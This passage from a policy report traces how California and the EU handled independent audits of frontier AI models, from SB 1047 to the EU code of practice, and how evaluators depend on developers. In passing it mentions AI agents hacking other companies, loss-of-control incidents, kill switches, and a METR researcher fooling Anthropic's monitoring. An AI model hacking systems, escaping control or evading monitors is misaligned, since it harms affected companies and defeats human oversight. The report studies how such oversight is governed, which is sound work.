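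The companies had asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did, though his veto message does not show whether they persuaded him or he already agreed with them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Neither objection had much to do with the audit provisions, which were vetoed with the rest of the bill.

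### The expert working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly criticised the bill.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments. Its main proposals included independent third-party evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of risks (Ramirez, 2025, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), followed in June and drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. It took no position on any bill. The group added that evidence had grown since March that models could contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons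 risks. Part of this evidence came from leading developers' published reports on their own models, so obtaining it didn't require an outside evaluator.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing project called CalCompute. In July 2025, about three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The timing and the match with the report's advice make this the clearest case in California of experts changing a bill's text. But SB 1047 had already contained a duty to write safety protocols. The group's help was mostly political, because Wiener could now present disclosure rules as the advice of the governor's own experts.

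Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the bill's sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, another non-profit. In explaining the bill, they quoted a passage from the International AI Safety Report about the dangers of acting on thin evidence and of waiting for more. A legislator could have used the passage to argue for or against the bill.

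The July version also required audits. According to San Francisco Public Press, which described the plan before it was dropped, independent experts would have checked from 2030 whether developers were keeping their safety promises and whether their safeguards worked. The auditors would have had access to any material they reasonably needed, and the attorney general would have received the results.

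By September, legislators had removed the independent audits from the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the omission of the audits first among the changes. Legislators also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

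The governor's experts recommended third-party evaluation in June, but within three months legislators dropped it as a concession to the bill's opponents. They kept the experts' advice on disclosure. The experts' standing evidently helped with provisions that the industry could accept.

SB 53 took effect in 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and they must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Reports on risks from models that companies use internally also go to the office, but the law exempts them from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot see them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) traces the law's general approach to the 2025 report. The state trusts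 companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then check the claims. The checking is the weaker part of this approach because the law does not require audits.

### Rules for auditors whom nobody has to hire

The idea that replaced compulsory audits was older than SB 53. In a 2019 paper, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private organisations to regulate AI developers. Fathom, the non-profit that claims credit for the audit model in the federal FRONTIER Act, promoted a version of this idea in California through Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The bill was before the California Senate in spring 2025, more than a year before Obernolte and Trahan published their federal draft. Fathom's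 claim therefore has some independent support.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a state registry of AI auditors in a second bill, AB 1405. In June 2026, she and McNerney agreed to combine their efforts, and legislators temporarily made SB 813 conditional on AB 1405.

#### Who asked for what

The best evidence about this stage is *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for a hearing on 1 July 2026. The staff identified several California bills since 2025 that had once required independent audits, on subjects from health care to chatbots for children. Legislators had removed the requirement from three of them, including SB 53, and Newsom had vetoed a fourth. Others were still pending.

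To explain the failures, the staff quoted a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked common standards or any way to discipline bad auditors. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. On this reading, SB 813 and AB 1405 addressed the problem the industry raised.

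That explanation is a bit generous to the objectors. Illinois had no such framework either, yet it had just passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

The staff's evidence about AI auditing was mostly old or came from companies. They described an airline booking program that favoured its owner's flights in the 1980s, a 2016 test by the news organisation ProPublica of software that predicts reoffending, and complaints from Twitter users about a photo-cropping tool. For frontier AI, they quoted Anthropic at length. In 2024, Anthropic wanted testing rules to develop gradually, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The staff mentioned no findings by METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator of frontier models.

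When Encode asked for changes to SB 813, the bill proposed a seven-member commission to write auditing standards, and the governor would have appointed most of its members. Encode wanted the Legislature to appoint some, and McNerney agreed to amend the bill so that the Assembly's Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would choose one each. This would count as a success under Dür's method, which compares what groups want with the outcome.

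The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven-member commission could have the expertise to write standards for every use of AI. Committee staff suggested giving the commission's work to an existing agency or using specialist working groups. By the end of August, the commission had been removed from the bill, which also undid Encode's victory. The final law gives the commission's remaining tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which must convene working groups. The order of events suggests that the Chamber's objection mattered, though cost or the governor's preferences could also have led to the commission's removal.

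Accountants gained favourable provisions even though they were not among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. The July amendments reserved a seat on the commission for a practising accountant with experience in AI. That seat was later removed, but under AB 1405, licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the rules on independence and reporting. The analysis does not identify who asked for this, and such records miss a good deal of the influence on a bill.

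On 30 August, the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against the final text, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

#### The two tiers

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. A legal guide on Mondaq explains how they divide auditors into two tiers.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to be registered. A covered audit checks whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit when a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports for ten years and describe the limits of each audit.

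SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above this. An auditor can apply to become an independent verification organisation, or IVO, if it can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems themselves. The state can suspend this status if, for instance, the auditor misrepresents its findings or has a serious conflict of interest.

From 2029, a firm that wants to check whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires the developer to publish will have to register. The firm can also apply to be an IVO if it wants the state to recognise its skill at judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But the chaptered law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

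The day after that signing, Newsom approved SB 1119, which requires independent audits of how companion chatbots protect children, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California now has a stricter audit rule for companies that sell companion chatbots than for those that train the most capable models.

### One provision from start to finish

If developers don't have to hire an auditor, they need another reason to do it. SB 813 originally offered them protection in court, but legislators reduced that protection in later drafts.

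| Version | What an audit or certificate would do for a developer |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | If someone sues over harm from its AI, the court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the other side proves otherwise |
| 16 June 2026 | No presumption, though failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable |
| 1 July 2026, committee amendments | An audit under a standard published by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
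| 9 September 2026, final law | The same phrase, but the audit need only follow a standard that the state has identified |

Suppose an AI agent empties a shop's bank account and the shop sues the developer. Under the version summarised in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the court would have presumed that a certified developer had been careful. The shop would have needed evidence to overturn that presumption, probably from inside the company. Under the final law, the developer can tell the court about its audit, the shop can reply that the auditor missed the fault, and the court weighs both. Since courts normally consider relevant evidence anyway, the provision may add very little. The lawyers on Mondaq call its meaning unclear but think an audit might count in a developer's favour.

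The wording changed from "published" to "identified" because the commission was dropped. California no longer plans to write its own auditing standards under SB 813, so the law has to refer to standards written by others.

None of the rival explanations fully accounts for this provision. The presumption would have shielded developers from lawsuits, so its removal counts against the view that the industry wrote the law. It was also the main incentive in the model that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, was promoting, so Fathom's help with drafting did not secure it. Consumer groups and lawyers for injured people often oppose such shields and may well have pressed for its removal. But the presumption was removed at some point in a period of more than 13 months, and committee staff attributed the July wording only to "stakeholder feedback". Nothing in the record suggests that a new finding about AI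 systems prompted the change.

### The executive order and the November report

Nine days after he signed the two laws, Newsom asked whether they went far enough. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the deadline for the IVO rules forward from January 2028 to May 2027 and told the Government Operations Agency to open the registry of auditors by December 2027. It also gave the agency until 16 November to recommend, with the help of national experts, whether the state could:

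- make large developers host IVOs on their premises for regular audits
- have independent organisations verify the safety documents that SB 53 requires
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works
- extend incident reporting to cases in which a company loses control of its AI

Newsom justified this by citing attempts to make bioweapons with AI, agents that had hacked other companies, and company leaders' calls for a slower pace and stricter rules. He did not name any evaluator or any report on the incidents.

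The kill switch and outside audits had already appeared in SB 1047, as Wiener quickly pointed out. The proposal to place evaluators inside developers resembles one Amodei had made six days earlier, which Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to follow. METR had already worked this way inside Anthropic, but a governor could now propose the practice knowing that two of the largest developers had accepted it.

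The last item came from the incidents themselves. SB 53 covers only serious outcomes such as deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face probably caused none of these. An official could see this gap by comparing OpenAI's announcement with the law.

The advisers were Hadfield, whose idea the IVOs were based on; Rob Reich of Stanford; Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden; and Jason Goldman, a former executive at Google and Twitter. Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main ones. The state would set baseline standards, developers would undergo independent testing throughout training and use, and officials could order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use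 of AI to design more powerful AI.

CalMatters adds that the report proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Under the proposal, the state would also license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. The report covers only catastrophic risk, not job losses, discrimination or children's safety.

Newsom presented the report in Washington rather than Sacramento. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* describes him as a likely 2028 presidential contender and notes that a run of computer outages had made the public nervous about AI that week. The timing was a coincidence, since he had set the release date two months earlier. He called the plan a template for the federal government and mocked two members of Trump's cabinet.

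Safety groups praised the result. Tino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged. In 2025, he helped to lead the expert group whose work this report continues. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, and another to OpenAI. Haas would see an expert community extending its reach, while a critic might see the industry hiring the people who advise on its regulation. These moves also make it hard to tell how much of the experts' influence in California comes from their standing and how much from the industry's consent.

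### Which explanation fits each turn

Up to August 2026, industry consent best explains what happened to the audit requirement. Companies that opposed SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and the auditing laws of 2026 explicitly state that developers need not be audited. Committee staff themselves gave the reason for the change to SB 53, which is about the best evidence of legislators' motives one can expect.

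There is evidence, though, that the leading developers' consent did not decide what California required. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted compulsory testing, and it and OpenAI had supported compulsory audits in Illinois. If their consent had been decisive, California could have required audits that summer. Perhaps the trade associations mattered more, since they speak for many companies that are not frontier developers. But SB 813 passed easily even though TechNet opposed it and the Chamber wanted major changes. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI shifted its position on the two bills in the week that Newsom signed them, by which time the Legislature had already voted.

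The mechanisms came from the bills' sponsors. California probably would not have a category called an independent verification organisation without Fathom, and the groups behind SB 1047 kept a set of proposals in circulation until the governor wanted them. Sponsors had much less control over whether any of the provisions were binding.

The incidents explain the timing of the executive order but not the laws that came just before it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, while SB 813 was still before the Assembly. In August, legislators removed the commission from the bill and made explicit that audits were voluntary. If alarm had been driving their changes, they should have made the bill stricter. Newsom reopened the question only after the incidents were followed by the resignations and the company leaders' appeals in September.

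Newsom's political ambitions surely affected how he presented his decisions. But an ambitious governor might veto a bill to keep the technology industry friendly, or back a strict one to look tough on it, so ambition is compatible with everything he did between 2024 and 2026. It also can't explain why he asked about loss-of-control incidents in particular. He also issued his first executive order on AI in 2023, before most voters cared about the issue.

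The evidence is weakest for influence through exclusive information. No official document from these two years attributes a change in the audit provisions to something only an evaluator or safety researcher could have known. Evaluators may have briefed legislators privately, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, may have added to the alarm, but every fact Newsom cited in September was available from companies or the press.

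The most likely exception concerns the evaluators' own dependence on developers. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they had to be careful if they wanted companies to let them back in. In October, a METR employee told a state Senate hearing about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. A month later, the experts recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them. Only evaluators could report this pressure firsthand, but others had already compared their position to that of credit-rating agencies in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, and the recommendation has not so far become law.

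### California in December 2026

At the start of December, California still did not require developers to submit their frontier models to an outside audit. Legislators were due back on 7 December, when they could introduce new bills. In September, Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session, and after the November report AVERI urged him to call one or act under his existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiener is leaving for Congress and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

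The decision will probably fall to Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January. He has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He also said that companies should not grade their own safety and that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", which suggests he supports compulsory audits but does not quite commit him to them. On his campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* page, he promised a process that includes industry input "but is not captured by it". Objections removed the audit duty from SB 53, and his first bill will show whether it can survive them.

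## The European Union's AI Act and code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models asks developers to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, whereas California's legislators dropped compulsory audits after industry objected. The code is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, a binding law the EU adopted in 2024. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, amend and adopt them. Outside groups could formally comment on both the law and the code.

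### What groups asked for in 2020

From February to June 2020, the Commission invited comments on a white paper that set out options for a future AI law. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) used 505 of the 1,216 responses to compare what different groups wanted. It excluded 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent about 40% of the 505.

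Respondents had rated items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the ratings of six possible harms, such as discrimination and threats to safety, into a score for concern. They averaged the ratings of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for strictness.

| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Strictness |
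|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research bodies | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs, including consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every type of group wanted regulation, but businesses were less worried and wanted less of it. Tallberg and colleagues' explanation is that businesses put more weight on innovation because they seek profit, while the other groups put more weight on protecting people. The gap was wider in countries with a strong commercial AI sector. They suggest this is because companies there have more to gain from a European market and other groups there have already run into problems with AI. The data fit these explanations but are not a direct test of them.

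Technology companies' strictness scores did not reliably differ from those of other businesses, but the sample included only about 50 technology companies, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The study records the preferences that groups expressed to the Commission a year before there was a draft law, but it cannot show whether those preferences influenced the Commission. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) wrote in a preprint of the article that these groups' influence on the final Act "remains to be determined".

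The study measures preferences only roughly, since a company and a union can both give human oversight a 5 and have very different rules in mind. It also counts unions together with public authorities, so it can't show what unions alone wanted. None of the six requirements concerned outside assessment, though some groups raised it in their written answers. One NGO, which works on the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to check whether companies complied.

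### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal based duties on an AI system's intended use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended use, since other companies can build it into many different products, so the proposal left unclear what the model's developer would have to do.

Slovenia, then chairing the Council's negotiations, added general-purpose systems to the draft in November 2021, but mainly to say that the strict rules would not apply to them automatically. France took over the chair and proposed in May 2022 that developers of these systems should have some duties. The Future of Life Institute had been asking the EU to cover such systems since 2021. In April 2023, a group of researchers better known for their work on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, made the same demand, although their camp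 and the institute's disagree about much else.

*The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that American technology companies had tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the law and preferred to leave the duties with the businesses that build products on their models. The report draws on official documents and about a dozen interviews with Brussels insiders and experts.

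In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of foundation models. Tallberg and colleagues recount that about 150 business executives responded with an open letter asking for laxer rules. They also cite a *Time* report that OpenAI, whose chief executive had publicly called for regulation, had lobbied the EU to weaken the law. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models in place of binding duties. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against the Parliament's version.

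The Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023, after negotiating for 36 hours. Under it, developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models would also have to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

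Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, says that the deal severely watered down the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The claim about safeguards is fair. But the deal did keep some binding duties on these models, although the three governments had wanted none.

It is hard to say who got general-purpose models added to the Act. Charbel-Raphael calls the Parliament decisive, but he also lists this addition among the changes whose real source the public does not know. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 surely helped by making the subject urgent, although the issue had entered the draft a year earlier. Exclusive information probably mattered little, because any careful lawyer could find the gap in the Commission's proposal by reading it.

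### Who drafted the code

The code of practice was meant to turn the AI Act's general duties into specific steps. Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it from September 2024, and that about 1,000 participants could give them feedback.

Nine of the experts signed the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, led one of the three groups that wrote the chapter. One of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of that report. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of another group, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the study of California's law. Expert communities of the kind Haas's theory describes usually advise the people who write a text. Here the experts wrote it themselves, though the Commission and the member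 states still had to approve it.

Developers had their own meetings with the chairs. The Commission's notice of November 2024, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, says that a workshop for developers had already fed into that draft. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 of the companies invited to these workshops, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations, which included civil society groups, universities and companies that do not build such models, could not attend. Sources told the investigators that the organisers did not share the minutes with them either, despite promising to.

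These organisations instead took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models) normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments.

Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said officials were by then telling them that only minor changes were possible.

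### The clause on outside evaluators

The first draft asked developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of the most capable models, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reports. The AI Office or outside evaluators could do the testing.

A second draft followed in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the third draft made it harder than the second for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. It welcomed this, but complained that the chairs had considerably weakened the code's other safeguards since the first draft. Industry bodies objected to the third draft's "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI Code out finally*. In the last round, a think tank called interface asked the chairs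 to require outside assessment by default, exempting a developer only if a four-week search had failed to find a qualified assessor.

The final text appeared in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it. Developers who sign the code "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", in addition to their own, unless:

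1. "the model is a similarly safe or safer model", or
2. they "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators" despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and despite promptly notifying the evaluators they identify.

Twenty business days is four weeks, so the second exception closely resembles what interface had asked for. A developer that uses this exception must also account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

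The first exception goes beyond interface's proposal. For example, a developer releasing a cheaper version of a model it already sells does not need outside evaluators if the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different way for a disaster to happen, and has no known differences that would make it riskier. A clearly more capable model would fail the benchmark condition, so the exception should not cover new frontier models.

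A weakness is that the older model need not have had an outside evaluation itself. Any model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the comparison if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer initially makes these judgements.

Where the clause applies, it addresses several of evaluators' complaints. Developers must give evaluators adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the text suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's test questions without permission. These provisions probably reflect evaluators' experience. But Casper and his co-authors, among others, had already argued publicly for deeper access, so the chairs could have written them without private information from an evaluator.

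Comparing drafts gives weaker evidence of influence here than it did in California. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs warned that they might later remove feedback they had just added, and that unchanged passages might be ones they had not yet reached, so a group whose words appeared in one draft could not assume that it had persuaded anyone.

### A place in the room and a better seat

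Charbel-Raphael says that the Commission at first planned to draft the code with industry alone, and that people working behind the scenes got civil society included. He does not name these people or cite documents. His own organisation worked on the code, so he may have direct knowledge of this, but he also wants to persuade readers that such work matters.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain partly supports this account. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that the process could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission included civil society although the AI Act did not oblige it to, while developers got direct access to the chairs. The safety advocates' claim and the complaint about access can therefore both be true, since civil society gained a great deal compared with an industry-only process but was at a clear disadvantage to the developers.

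The developers disagreed, and in January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed them. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society. Google was right about the numbers, but a few hours with the drafters give a developer more influence than one vote among hundreds on which question the drafters should answer. The Commission also had a practical reason to give developers this time, because it needed information they had about their models. Lobbying theories predict this exchange of information for access.

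Civil society groups also had fewer staff to read long technical drafts at short notice. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the process as inclusive thought its speed and technical difficulty kept some groups out. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the process. Other groups feared that taking part would legitimise a weak code, but that leaving would make it even weaker.

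Better access seems to have helped the big developers on some points. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers must assess. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording, in confidential papers to EU member states, that assessing this risk should be optional, and the third draft made it optional. Members of the European Parliament protested in March 2025 that the drafts were narrowing the law they had agreed, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

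The order of events fits the campaigners' view that the companies got their way, but the chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. Under the final code, developers should still consider discrimination when they look for risks, but the only risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

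Those four are close to the concerns of safety researchers. Fundamental rights groups lost ground during the drafting, while the clause on outside evaluators became firmer between the second and third drafts. The chairs' own views may explain some of this, and industry may also have had less to lose. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Several leading developers were already letting outsiders test their models.

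Developers' greatest leverage over the code was probably their ability to refuse to sign it. The code was voluntary, so it would have been nearly useless if they had all refused. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened early in 2025 not to sign, and the US government added pressure in April with a letter opposing the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final version, but Meta refused.

### Outside experts in enforcement

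Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Act gives a formal role to a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. In principle, this lets outsiders who notice a problem trigger an inquiry into records they could not obtain themselves. Charbel-Raphael lists the selection of the panel's members among the decisions made out of public view.

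The AI Office needs this kind of help. When the chairs finished the code, they warned that the office's staff were excellent but too few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. METR's contract on loss of control and a consortium the Commission chose to work on evaluations fill part of the gap.

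Developers' reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has relied on these experts since August. Researchers and civil society groups have no right to see the evidence. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's law on online platforms lets approved researchers request data, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

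### What consultation makes visible

Formal consultation leaves a good public record of who took part and what they said they wanted. Without the 2020 questionnaire, Tallberg and colleagues could not have compared 505 organisations on the same scale. The code's drafts and the names of the experts who wrote it are also public, which is not the case for most bills.

The record contains much less evidence of why anything changed. In California, committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. The chairs of the European code said only that they had drawn on feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts and had made difficult trade-offs. The public knows about Google's and Microsoft's identical requests because campaigners saw papers the companies had sent to national governments outside the consultation. If interface had proposed its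 four-week search in a private call, there would be no public evidence of its possible influence on the clause.

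## How auditors depend on the companies they assess

The EU code leaves each developer to find its own outside evaluators and agree terms with them. Evaluators elsewhere also largely depend on developers for access, because unreleased models and internal records belong to the developer. A developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back, so officials who rely on such reports need to know what the evaluator stood to lose.

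Suppose an evaluator has an unflattering finding. It will publish if

value of publishing > chance of losing access × value of future access

Suppose publishing a finding is worth 3 to an evaluator and future access is worth 20. If publishing brings a 10% chance of losing access, the expected loss is 2 and the evaluator publishes. At 20% the expected loss is 4, and the evaluator leaves the finding out, even if nobody at the developer has made a threat. An evaluator would publish proof of an imminent disaster even if it were very likely to lose access, so we would expect dependent evaluators to leave out minor embarrassments and unfavourable comparisons more often than main conclusions.

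### Four forms of dependence

Developers largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators can depend on developers for access, money and permission to publish, and the two groups often share staff and friends.

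#### Access

METR needs developers' consent for most of its assessments of particular models and companies. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 of these assessments since 2023 and marks 19 as partnerships. The other three tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the companies will want to work with them again, CalMatters reports.

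METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about how METR's dependence on companies affected the report. METR let companies withdraw unannounced, partly to maintain good relations with them. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these omissions probably did not change them. But a senator choosing which company to summon might have found the missing comparisons more useful than the conclusions.

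Developers also decide how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its tests and then got only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions, so readers of SecureBio's results can at least see how little time it had.

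#### Payment

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has another reason to please the developer. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

METR "has not accepted funding from AI companies", which it can afford because donors have become generous. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. However, METR has disclosed that the companies' free computing credits and its work on their unreleased models give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR had refused fees for years when Saurous described the pressure, so fees cannot be the only cause of that pressure.

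Critics often compare paid AI auditors with the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. This misleads investors even if every agency is honest. For example, if a bond has a 4% risk of default and three agencies estimate it at 3%, 4% and 5%, a seller that publishes only the first estimate makes the bond look safer than it is. Agencies that keep losing business to the most lenient rival then have a reason to become lenient themselves.

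The comparison fits a paid auditor better than it fits METR, which can lose access but not fees. It would fit many more evaluators if a law required audits and let each developer choose and pay its auditor.

#### Control of publication

Some developers have required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. METR had more freedom with the Frontier Risk Report, but it mentioned a company's redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

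METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether the summary omitted a point because the evaluators had found nothing or because OpenAI had removed the finding.

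#### Shared staff and social ties

METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some employees of AI companies. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one evaluation that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with company staff. A tester may accept an explanation from a friend that she would have questioned from a stranger, perhaps without realising it.

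METR has done some of its closest work with Anthropic. The company took part in ten of the 19 partnerships on METR's list (OpenAI took part in 12), including all three reviews of a developer's own risk report. An Anthropic employee also initiated the exercise in which a METR researcher tested the company's monitoring from inside. A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems true of all four companies in the pilot, but METR still published that its researcher had fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort.

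Evaluators have rules for some conflicts of interest. Apollo Research recuses anyone it considers to have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. METR recently adopted a policy of weighing the skills it needs against possible bias. Neither can do much about the small size of the field, which Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, puts at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met company staff during their careers.

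### The pledges of September 2026

Before September, developers' written policies committed them to very little outside evaluation. OpenAI promised to work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised to do so "as appropriate" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

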